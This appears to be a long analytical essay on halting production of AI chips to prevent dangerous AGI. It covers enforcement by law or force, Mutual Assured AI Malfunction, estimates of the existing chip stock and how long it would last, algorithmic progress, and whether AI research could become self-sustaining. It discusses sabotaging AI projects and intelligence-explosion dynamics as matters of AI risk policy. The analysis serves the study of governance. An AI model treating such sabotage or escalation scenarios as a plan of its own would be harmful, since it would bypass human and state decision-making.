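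In a similar exchange elsewhere under the same post, one reader counted destroying every fab as a pivotal act that needs no dangerous AI, because hardware is what holds AI back. The reader said Yudkowsky thinks the missing piece is a clever algorithm instead. The commenter Vaniver replied that the hard part would be obtaining the means and persuading a state to use them, not finding the fabs, and that anyone who could do this could presumably persuade the same state to dismantle the equipment peacefully, without killing thousands of bystanders.

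Vaniver's argument is strong where the persuaded state hosts the fabs, but weaker where they are in another country whose government remains unconvinced. The persuaded state cannot dismantle those fabs by decree, so it has to choose between bargaining, coercion and leaving them alone. Most of the practical difference between law and force arises in these cases.

### Who could do it, and for how long

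Gwern judged in *Slowing Moore's Law* that states could disable the fabs but terrorists could not. Yudkowsky makes a broader case against private violence in his 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. If somebody ruined one AI company, he argues, the others would buy its share of the chips, and Nvidia would still sell everything it could make. In his view, shutting down 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of the people at risk, but only delay everyone's death a little. He contrasts this with campaigns against coal power, where stopping one plant in one state does a small but lasting good.

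Yudkowsky therefore accepts force only to back up law. States must be the ones to use it, it must apply everywhere, and its rules must be clear enough in advance that everyone can avoid it. He blames some wars on a lack of such clarity, and cites the view that Hitler misread polite British warnings about Poland. He also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear non-proliferation despite hating each other, because leaders on both sides expected to fare badly in a nuclear war.

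On this view, both force and law are needed. Without law, force would have to continue indefinitely against owners who had never agreed to stop and had every reason to rebuild. A law that nobody would enforce would stop only the governments that already wanted to stop. MIRI's moratorium plan partly reflects this view by allowing unilateral action as a last resort.

A critic of Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an enforced ban imagined China ordering the United States to close its AI datacentres or face attack. The Americans would probably start hiding datacentres. When the deadline passed, China would either back down, having achieved nothing, or attack and risk nuclear war. The critic granted that Yudkowsky wanted many countries to commit together, but a nuclear-armed country that refused to sign would create the same situation. Threatening chip production would carry the same risk of war, but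 the threatened country could not hide its fabs.

Critch admits in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that his alternative, a process shared among many institutions, requires solving many coordination problems, but he still thinks it safer than a single AI company acting alone. In the comments on Critch's post, Yudkowsky defended his example of "burn all GPUs" as a way to be frank about how scary such actions are, since vague proposals sound less scary than they are. A treaty on fabs likewise sounds mild if it doesn't specify what happens to a country that builds one anyway.

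Controls on chip production are easier to enforce than controls on chip sales. The American government relies on private companies to carry out its export controls on chips, and according to Schneier on Security's *The Semiconductor Industry and Regulatory Compliance*, this is not working. American chips have turned up in Russian weapons. To restrict sales, a government has to know where each chip goes after it leaves the factory, often through several resellers, whereas to stop production it only has to check that a closed production line stays closed.

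A voluntary halt by suppliers would take the least capability of any option, at least in principle. ASML could stop selling and servicing EUV machines, or TSMC could stop accepting orders for AI chips, without any military force. But the companies probably couldn't sustain it. Yudkowsky remarks that if Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, Google would fire and replace him. The same would happen to an ASML chief executive who gave up most of the company's revenue over a risk that shareholders doubt.

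Governments would also intervene. In 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself the power to overrule the management of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, because it was worried about the chip supply. Having done this for chips that cost a few cents, it would hardly let ASML close. Suppliers could keep refusing to sell only if the states that regulate them supported the refusal, which would then in effect be control by law.

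### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose another use of force, against AI projects instead of chip production. They argue that a state close to sole control of a superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival whether it kept control of the system or lost it. Rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the expectation of sabotage should deter states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build AI datacentres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

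MAIM would take much less capability than either melting the GPUs or closing the fabs. A state would need to act only against the few projects closest to superintelligence, which run on the largest and most visible clusters. However, it would need better intelligence than mutual assured destruction requires. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after a nuclear attack that nobody could miss. Under MAIM, it has to act before a rival builds superintelligence, based on its own estimate of how close the rival is. If it acts too early, it may start a war over a project that would never have succeeded, and if it acts too late, the deterrent has failed. States would also have to maintain the threat for as long as anyone could build superintelligence.

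MAIM does not stop AGI either, because states could all keep developing AI at a similar pace without any of them making the kind of bid for dominance that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want a general halt, and they regard access to AI chips as a future basis of national power. They compare the chips to uranium, which gave the states that secured it the power to enforce rules and limit the spread of weapons. So they want governments to know where the chips are and keep them away from terrorists and small pariah states.

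They also advise states to make high-end AI chips at home, to secure the supply and avoid the dangers around Taiwan. But a supply chain that can survive a blockade of Taiwan can also survive an attempt to halt production there. With leading-edge fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, any one state would find it much harder to stop production by force, partly because attacking American fabs would mean attacking a nuclear power.

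New American plants would complicate a treaty less than new plants in countries that now make no advanced chips. Any serious agreement on chips would include the United States anyway, whereas each new chipmaking country would be another party whose consent a halt would need. The new plants would still need ASML's EUV machines, so the lithography chokepoint would stay about as narrow as before.

### The price of closing the fabs

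Closing leading-edge fabs would also stop the production of processors for phones, laptops and the servers that hospitals, banks and telephone networks run on. Most chips in cars and medical devices come from older processes, so a law could spare them by covering only the newest production lines. Force would be less selective, since TSMC makes older chips too, often on the same sites, and suppliers and engineers serve both kinds of plant. When cheap chips ran short in 2021, carmakers around the world were unable to finish millions of vehicles. The worst result could be a war between China and the United States, two nuclear powers that have spent decades avoiding one. Most leading-edge production is in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and the United States arms, and neither would be likely to believe that the other had disabled Taiwanese fabs purely out of concern about AI. Even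 without a war, a forced halt there would deprive the world of its main source of advanced chips.

### How much of the saving is technical

Stopping chip production would take far less capability than finding and disabling every AI chip. The targets would be a few dozen plants at public addresses rather than thousands of sites, many of them unknown, and closing a factory doesn't require an AI more advanced than today's. Production would also be easier to keep stopped. Someone would have to watch for rebuilding for as long as the halt lasted, but a new fab takes years to build in plain sight, while a hidden cluster can start work in weeks.

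The hard part is how other states would react. In Yudkowsky's example, an AGI able to melt every GPU could presumably withstand governments that objected, and much of the capability it needs is for that. An ordinary government that closes fabs lacks this advantage, so it has to win the other powers' consent or be ready to fight them. This makes the plan extremely ambitious diplomatically, even though it is technically modest.

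Fewer countries would have to agree to a halt in leading-edge chip production than to a ban on AI development, which has to cover nearly every country with a large datacentre. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A production halt would need Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China, along with the Netherlands, Germany and Japan for the equipment and materials. But China would have to give up an industry it has spent heavily to build, and the United States would have to shut down the suppliers of its most valuable companies.

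If the existing chips are enough for AGI, even the technical advantage of stopping production disappears, because someone would still have to find those chips, including the ones in small clusters. Jackson Wagner, another commenter on *AGI Ruin*, asked whether anyone had seriously analysed how much useful compute a state could disable by taking over the fabs and the big datacentres. He wanted to know whether the figure was about 90 percent, or much lower because too many GPUs would remain scattered around the world.

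## What could be trained on the chips that already exist?

The effect of closing the fabs would depend on how many AI chips already existed and how many a dangerous training run needs.

### Counting the chips

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. The number of physical chips was about the same, because older models weaker than the H100 offset newer, stronger ones. The stock had tripled during 2025, and Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2023.

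Growth in compute sales has slowed since the rush that followed ChatGPT. According to Epoch AI, the compute sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. An older estimate, fitted to sales from 2022 onwards, put the doubling time at seven months. The newer estimate is a better guide to the near future because the surge of 2023 no longer inflates it. The total stock of compute grew 2.6-fold in the latest year of data, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which collects its findings up to November 2026.

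If the stock grows by that factor during 2026 too, it will reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Recent sales make this projection plausible. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, a tenth of what the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

Not all of these chips are running. Epoch AI assumed that chips go into operation three to six months after their sale, which would mean that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 and another 4 to 8 million were in transit, in storage or in unfinished data centres. The lag is uncertain. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks, but Nvidia may record a sale before the buyer has the chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* points out that chips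 also sit in warehouses when there is no electricity for them. The estimate does not separate these from chips that are only waiting to be installed.

If chip production had stopped at the end of 2025, the compute in operation would have kept growing for months, by between a quarter and two thirds, as companies installed chips they had already bought.

### How reliable the count is

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates sales from revenue. For Nvidia, it takes the AI computing revenue reported each quarter, splits it among chip models using what executives tell investors, and divides each model's share by an estimated average price. For the third quarter of 2025, this gives about 541,000 B300 chips at roughly $43,000 each. A B300 performs about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, so these chips count as 1.37 million H100-equivalents.

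Sales figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on the method. He said that by October 2025, outside China, Nvidia had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell estimate was about 15 percent too low, but its Hopper estimate was too high, so its total in H100-equivalents was only about 7 percent below the total from Huang's figures.

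Other companies disclose less. Google doesn't publish TPU sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* infers them from Broadcom's revenue. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates. Most of its 90 percent intervals span a factor of about two. Even an error that large in the total would shift the conclusions below by less than a year of growth.

The count's omissions matter more for a halt. It leaves out gaming GPUs, which some AI developers use, and the chips of smaller designers. It also measures each chip by the number of 8-bit operations it can perform in theory, which ignores memory and the speed of connections between chips. According to an Epoch AI index that accounts for both, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the count in H100-equivalents grew 2.6-fold. The chips made in 2026 may therefore be more useful for running an advanced AI than their share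 of the total suggests.

### Who has them

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most, about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own much less. They mostly rent their compute, which Epoch AI estimates at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and a million or more for Anthropic. Together with the AI laboratories of Google, Meta and xAI, they probably used less than half of all running compute. Much of the rest ranks posts and advertisements, serves other companies' customers or runs models that anyone can download.

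The United States has most of the chips. Customs records and estimates of domestic production suggest that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 went there and about 10 percent went to China, including chips China made itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found similar shares in a dataset of large AI clusters, with 75 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China. The American government could therefore reach most of the world's stock through a few companies under its own law. The chips outside its reach are a small share of the total, but there are still many of them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

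### How far the stock would go

The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate is that of Grok 4, a model xAI released in July 2025, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Developers publish little about their newest models, so there may have been larger runs since. With $n$ H100s, each doing $10^{15}$ useful FLOP per second, repeating it would take

$$t = \frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{n \times 10^{15}}$$

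seconds. That comes to about 58 days for 100,000 chips and about 6 days for a million.

MIRI's researchers assume the speed of $10^{15}$ operations per second, about half of the H100's 8-bit specification. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives that specification as 1,979 trillion operations per second. At the practical speed of $4 \times 10^{14}$ used earlier, the same run would take 100,000 chips about 145 days.

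Several companies have clusters of that size. The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, reached about 700,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in just over eight days. xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken it, and the company has been aiming for 1.4 million there.

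The first of the four tests for a halt compared the compute needed for AGI, $C$, with the most that one developer could get from existing chips in a run of tolerable length, $K$. If 100 days is tolerable, New Carlisle alone gives a $K$ of about $6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, 12 times the compute of Grok 4's run. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 would give 29 times Grok 4's compute, Google's 86 times, and all the chips sold by then about 350 times. The larger figures are upper limits, because to get near them a company would have to stop serving its customers and train one model across distant data centres, where chips lose time waiting for each other's results.

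The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest training runs would reach 12 times Grok 4's compute a year and a half after Grok 4, and 86 times after nearly three years. So even if chip production had halted at the end of 2025, the largest training runs could have kept growing at their usual pace until 2027 or 2028.

These numbers are also relevant to Wagner's question. Suppose a state took over the fabs and big datacentres at the end of 2025 and disabled 90 percent of useful compute. The remaining 10 percent, about 2 million H100-equivalents, could repeat Grok 4's training in three days if somebody assembled them in one place. The same training would take a month with 1 percent of the compute, and about nine and a half months with 0.1 percent, or 20,000 H100-equivalents.

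So disabling 90 percent of the chips would not prevent a run of a size that developers had already reached, but it would hinder a larger one much more. If AGI needs $10^{29}$ FLOP, 200 times as much as Grok 4, the 2 million remaining chips would take 19 months and 200,000 would take 16 years.

### How long the chips would last

Epoch AI does not subtract broken or retired chips from its total. The omission makes little difference while sales are growing so fast that recent chips make up most of the total, but it would matter a great deal after a halt, because lost chips would not be replaced.

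If a fraction $q$ of the chips fails each year, the fraction left after $n$ years is $(1-q)^n$. At 10 percent a year, 59 percent remain after five years and 35 percent after ten. At 20 percent a year, 33 percent remain after five years and 11 percent after ten. Of the 52 million H100-equivalents projected to exist at the end of 2026, more than 5 million would remain a decade later even at the higher rate.

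An annual loss rate of 10 to 20 percent looks reasonable for planning, though nobody has run millions of AI chips for ten years to find out. Meta published one of the few detailed records of chip faults in 2024, when it described the training of its Llama 3 model. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted the run 220 times, which is equivalent to about 9 faults per 100 chips per year. Permanent losses were probably lower, because a restart clears some faults and a repair fixes others. But these chips were nearly new, and electronics wear out faster as they age.

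Owners usually retire chips before they break, once newer ones save enough electricity and floor space on the same work to justify replacing them. For leading designs, the median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years, according to Epoch AI. This economic lifetime depends on a steady supply of better chips, which a halt would end. Electricity for an H100, including its cooling and its share of the server, costs about $1,000 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the chip costs roughly $25,000 new, so owners would keep almost any chip that still worked.

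Owners could also keep more servers running by moving parts between them. Suppose 59 percent of GPUs survive for five years and a server needs all eight of its GPUs to work. Without swapping, only about 1.5 percent of servers would still be complete ($0.59^8$). With swapping, owners could put nearly all the surviving GPUs into full servers, as long as enough power supplies, CPUs and network cards had survived too. Technicians can replace a whole GPU module fairly easily, but they can't do much about a failed stack of high-bandwidth memory, because it is bonded into the same package as the GPU's processor. Owners could also run chips cooler and below full power, which should make them last longer but run somewhat slower.

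Waiting for the chips to fail is therefore a poor plan. If 20 percent were lost each year, 52 million H100-equivalents would take 28 years to shrink to the 100,000 that can repeat Grok 4's training in two months. At 10 percent, it would take almost 60 years. Failure rates may rise as the chips age, but a halt that has lasted for decades has already either succeeded or collapsed for other reasons. Better algorithms would also probably cut the number of chips needed faster than failures reduced the supply.

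### Stock against flow

MIRI researchers have given two different answers to how much the existing stock of chips matters. In July 2025, some of them argued that stopping new production would achieve most of the goal, because AI compute grows about tenfold in two years and new production soon far exceeds the existing stock. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues emphasized the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

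If the world's stock of compute grows 2.6-fold a year and chip production ends at the end of 2026, the world would have about 85 percent less compute at the end of 2028 than it otherwise would. But existing chips become a small share of the total only if production continues. After a halt, they would be the only chips available, and anyone who wanted to train a forbidden model would have to use them.

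How much the remaining 15 percent matters depends on $C$. If AGI needs a training run that only the clusters of 2028 could manage, the growth argument holds, and hidden chips from 2025 are a minor problem. If a run a few times the size of Grok 4's would be enough, the halt comes too late, and locating chips is nearly all of the work. A government that doesn't know which is true would have to prepare for both.

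How much could be trained depends more on when production stops than on anything else a government could control. The table shows how much training an owner of a quarter of the world's AI compute, roughly Google's share, could do in 100 days for different halt dates. The stocks for 2026 and 2028 are projections that assume the 2.6-fold growth continues.

| Production stops at the end of | World stock, in H100-equivalents | A quarter of it, running for 100 days | Multiple of Grok 4 |
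|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.6 million | $3.4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP | 7 |
| 2025 | 20 million | $4.3 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP | 86 |
| 2026 | 52 million | $1.1 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP | 220 |
| 2028 | 350 million | $7.6 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP | 1,500 |

Even a halt at the end of 2023, a year and a half before Grok 4 appeared, would have left enough chips to train a model of Grok 4's size, though doing so would have taken a quarter of the world's AI compute for about two weeks. The later rows show how much each year of delay adds to what could be trained. The figure for 2028 may be too high, because reaching it would require the industry's capital spending, already approaching $1 trillion a year, to keep rising steeply. Epoch AI doubts that compute can keep growing at recent rates for long without a dramatic change in the economy.

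Scher and colleagues add that delay would make chips more likely to spread to more places and the supply chain's bottlenecks more likely to loosen. The table includes neither effect, and both would make the remaining stock harder to control than its size suggests.

*What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, an undated forum post, guessed that an agreement among the heads of the main chip companies to stop might gain "a few months or a year". The way existing compute is divided among users allows a rough estimate. OpenAI used around a tenth of the world's running compute at the end of 2025 and had been quadrupling its compute each year. If it could not buy new chips, it could still outbid other users for old ones. Going from 10 to 40 percent of the world's compute would let it grow at the same pace for another year, and going to 80 percent would add six months.

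AI developers can rent chips that another developer has been using. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 is a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had been using for itself.

On these assumptions, a halt would hardly affect the leading developer for the first year or so, although it would immediately affect its competitors and everyone who rents chips for other purposes. A one-year pause would therefore gain very little, while a five-year pause might delay the largest training runs by three or four years. The forum post's guess seems about right for a short halt and too low for a long one.

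### Are the chips of 2026 enough for AGI?

Nobody knows whether the existing chips could train AGI, because nobody knows $C$, the amount of compute it would take. Epoch AI's researchers count chips but don't estimate how many AGI would require. Because of the same uncertainty, Scher and colleagues set their training limit hundreds of times below the compute used to train Grok 4.

Two comparisons with biology show how wide the uncertainty is. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, judged it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP per second would be enough to match the human brain's performance, given the right software. A person of 30 has lived for about a billion seconds, so on that estimate their brain has done about $10^{24}$ FLOP, which 100,000 H100s could do in under three hours. If machines could learn as efficiently as people do, the world would have had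 enough chips years ago. In the same year, Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines estimated that repeating evolution would take around $10^{41}$ FLOP. All 52 million H100-equivalents would need about 60 billion years for that.

Few people expect either extreme to be the real requirement. Current models learn from far more text than any person could read, so they are much less efficient than the brain, and developers don't need to repeat evolution. The figures in the table, from $10^{27}$ to $10^{30}$, lie between the two but much closer to the brain's. They weaken the hope that a halt in 2026 or later would come in time, though AGI could still require several orders of magnitude more compute than Grok 4.

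Compute looks like less of an obstacle to running AGI than to training it. If Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's compute is right and the software were as efficient as a brain, 52 million H100-equivalents could run tens of millions of human-level systems. Software a thousand times less efficient would still allow tens of thousands, comparable to the research staff of a large company, and they could work without sleeping. A halt in chip production would therefore have to prevent AGI from being trained, because the existing chips would be enough to run it.

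## How far could better algorithms make up for missing chips?

Closing the fabs would cap the number of AI chips in the world, but people could still find ways to do more with them. If researchers kept improving their methods at the recent pace during a halt, a training run that now needs a giant data centre might need only a couple of servers within a decade. It is much less certain that they could keep up that pace without new chips.

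### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers can measure algorithmic progress by comparing the compute used to train an old model and a new one that perform equally well. If the new one took a third as much, methods have become three times as efficient. Developers rarely train equally good models years apart, though, so in practice researchers fit a curve to many different models.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted one to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a known scaling law,

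$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $L$ is the model's error in predicting text, $N$ the number of adjustable values in the model, $D$ the amount of training text, and the rest are constants. They then let newer models behave as if $N$ and $D$ were larger than they really were, and estimated how fast this bonus grew. Training takes about $6ND$ FLOP, so a bonus in either one saves compute. They found that the compute needed for a given error had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3, and the interval runs from 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of 2 to 6.

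This covers only pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, and misses gains from later phases, such as training models to reason step by step. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) captures some of those gains by using test results instead of prediction error. It puts 179 models on one capability scale and assumes that a model's capability is $k \log F + b$, where $F$ is its training compute and $b$ measures the quality of its methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each family trained with a single recipe at several sizes, gave an average $k$ of 0.168. Among leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

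That estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on $k$. The Llama 2 family alone implies a factor of 4, Llama 3.1 implies 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no good reason to exclude it. When they tracked only the models with the most efficient methods at each date, the central figure was 9, with a range of 3 to 40. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists other estimates, including 3.5 and 10 times a year for all stages of training together.

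Matching a capability that someone else already has should be faster still. A latecomer can train a small model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. The 2025 estimates leave out models made this way. Today's best models would still exist after a halt, so small groups could copy much of what they do. But nobody can distil an AGI until someone has trained one, so these faster rates matter more for how AGI would spread than for when it would first appear.

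### A shrinking cluster

A training run that needs 100,000 H100s for two months is about the size of Grok 4's. For 16 H100s to do it in the same time, better algorithms would have to cut the compute requirement by a factor of 6,250. That would take about eight years if the requirement fell by a factor of 3 each year, and about five if it fell by a factor of 6. MIRI's draft treaty would not monitor a group of 16 H100s, so unmonitored chips could then do the run.

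| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the figure comes from | H100s needed after five years | Years until 16 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Small models, in the list by Cunningham and colleagues | 13,000 | 22 |
| 2.5 times | Largest models, in the same list | 1,000 | 9.5 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024, rounded | 410 | 8 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025, leading models | 13 | 5 |
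| 9 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025, most efficient methods | 2 | 4 |

The later years of this calculation are the least reliable. Sixteen H100s running for two months perform about $8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, so the example assumes that someone could train a model as capable as Grok 4 with roughly a quarter of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Ho and colleagues got a 22,000-fold gain by extending their trend from 2014 to 2023, but they never directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They warn that their work is not compelling evidence that people could train extremely small models to match much larger ones, since many innovations help only at large scale.

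Experiments on small models support the warning. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that at $10^{16}$ FLOP, about ten seconds of work for an H100, better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20, a smaller gain than better hardware provided. It also attributes 72 percent of the algorithmic gains at 2023 scales, measured logarithmically, to the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The run in the example is still millions of times larger than these experiments, so they don't show that the compute needed would stop shrinking. They do suggest that it would shrink in jumps, and more slowly as the runs got smaller.

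For the leading developers, a halt on chip production would still remove most of the growth. Their training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms add a threefold gain, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A halt would eventually cut that to threefold. Capability has risen roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute, so progress would continue at about 40 percent of its previous speed. That figure would be 30 percent if algorithmic gains were twofold a year, and 53 percent if they were sixfold.

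If AGI needed a thousand times more compute than existing chips can supply, better algorithms would close the gap in a little over six years if they became 3 times more efficient each year, and in under four years if they became 6 times more efficient. Halting chip production would also end improvements in the chips themselves, but these are small compared with the algorithmic gains. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year.

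### Do researchers need new chips?

These figures all come from a period when researchers had more compute every year. Researchers have to test ideas by training models, and most ideas fail. If experiments need ever more chips, freezing the stock of chips would slow algorithmic research as well as training.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by MIRI researcher Peter Barnett, estimates how much compute past discoveries used. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then estimated from the original papers the total FLOP of the experiments and the speed of the hardware. The inventors of the transformer used one machine with eight chips from 2016, and about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP in all. A single H100 could repeat those experiments in about a day.

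Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. About half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s, and about half under a cap equal to the total compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A quarter of the innovations used almost no FLOP, because they are faster ways to do the same arithmetic and researchers could check them without training a whole model.

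However, algorithmic innovations are taking more compute to develop. Excluding those that used almost none, the FLOP used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware 2.1-fold. On that trend, the median innovation of 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s. The 52 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2026 would still be enough for tens of thousands of such projects at once. The median project would need a million H100s about nine years after 2028, and a frozen stock of chips would then start to limit this research.

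The study may understate or overstate how much computing power algorithmic research needs. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, not the failures before them or the later tests at full scale, and closed laboratories such as OpenAI may work differently. But the researchers may have used more computing power than they needed because they had it, and people with fewer chips would probably run smaller experiments and stop the bad ones sooner. The main finding looks sound for a production halt, which would leave researchers with far more than eight H100s each.

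It is harder to tell whether more thinking can replace more experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which describes how far companies shift from staff to compute when wages rise relative to the price of compute. A value above 1 means that one can largely replace the other. A value near 0 means that research needs them in fixed proportions, so extra researchers without extra compute achieve almost nothing.

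Whitfill and Wu got both answers, depending on how they measured research compute. When they counted it in FLOP, the elasticity was 2.58. When they counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier model it could run, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data are too limited to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, the staff numbers don't separate researchers from salespeople, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. They took that ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90 percent of research and development compute went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The two sources probably draw the line between research and training in different places,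 but the ratio is a main input to the second result.

Even under the second result, a freeze on compute would stop extra researchers from speeding up progress but would not by itself slow research below its present pace. In that version of the model, progress depends on research compute divided by the compute of a frontier run. If both stop growing, the number of frontier-sized experiments stays the same.

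Progress would slow down for another reason if the research effort stopped growing. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have been rising about 2.4-fold a year, and a threefold yearly gain may need that growth, because the easiest ideas go first. In the simplest version of the growth model that economists use for research, efficiency depends on the total effort ever spent. If effort grew at a rate $g$ and then levelled off, efficiency after $t$ years would have improved by

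$$\frac{A(t)}{A(0)} = (1 + g t)^{r}$$

where $r$ is the return to research. With $g = 0.86$ (the logarithm of 2.4, roughly) and the $r$ of 1.28 that reproduces a threefold yearly gain, methods would become about 18 times more efficient in ten years, compared with 59,000 times at the old pace. If researchers often duplicate each other's work, so that doubling the staff raises output by only 41 percent, the ten-year gain is about 70.

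The eight years in the shrinking-cluster example could become many decades if nothing replaced the lost growth in research effort. But companies could still hire during a halt on chip production, and those that could no longer buy chips would have more money for researchers and a stronger reason to want better algorithms. AI might also replace the lost growth.

### AI systems doing the research

An AI that can do research makes the next AI better at research, so progress might feed itself without new chips or more people. Cunningham and colleagues worked out when this would happen. They call it self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up while human labour and compute stay fixed. The condition is that three effects multiplied together exceed 1:

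$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of capability on research} \times \text{effect of algorithms on capability} > 1$$

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 percent change in another. If their product is below 1, each round of improvement contributes less to the next, and growth gradually slows.

They measured capability with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. They estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if one more point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Judging by reports of how much AI tools speed up engineers, the gain per point seems to have been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. The feedback is therefore still too weak, but it has been getting stronger, and they don't rule out that it will soon cross the threshold. The 9 percent is a rough estimate based on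 what companies report about themselves.

They also explain why an acceleration might not last. Suppose training depends on two processes that each take half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cut that one's compute to zero, the total would only halve. Progress would speed up, then stall until AI could improve the other process too.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), of the research organisation GovAI, holds compute and the number of human researchers fixed, which is close to the situation after a production halt. The paper separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research each chip produces on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If only the share grows, a fixed number of chips has to cover more tasks, which limits research much as a fixed number of researchers would.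 If only the output per chip grows, the tasks that still need humans limit progress.

The share of tasks seems to be growing more than fast enough. Tadepalli inferred this from the length of task that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, and credited better software with 46 percent of the growth. The rest came from more training compute, which a halt would cut off. Output per chip seems to be growing only just fast enough. In logarithmic terms, efficiency has been growing by 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold, and research staff by 0.86. The ratio is 1.07, so each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling in efficiency needed to support the next doubling of effort.

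Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates, and progress became self-sustaining in 49 percent of them. He stresses that this figure is not a probability, because the inputs are too uncertain. The speed of efficiency gains matters most. Progress became self-sustaining in 85 percent of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency gains and in none of those with the slowest fifth.

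His result and the 9 percent estimate are compatible, since one describes where recent trends would lead and the other how strong the feedback is now. Tadepalli's model also ignores the compute that experiments need. If the second of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is right, fixed compute would limit progress even with an unlimited supply of AI researchers, and they think a runaway acceleration would then be implausible. But AI could weaken a halt without a runaway acceleration, just by keeping research effort growing for a few more years, as hiring has done until now.

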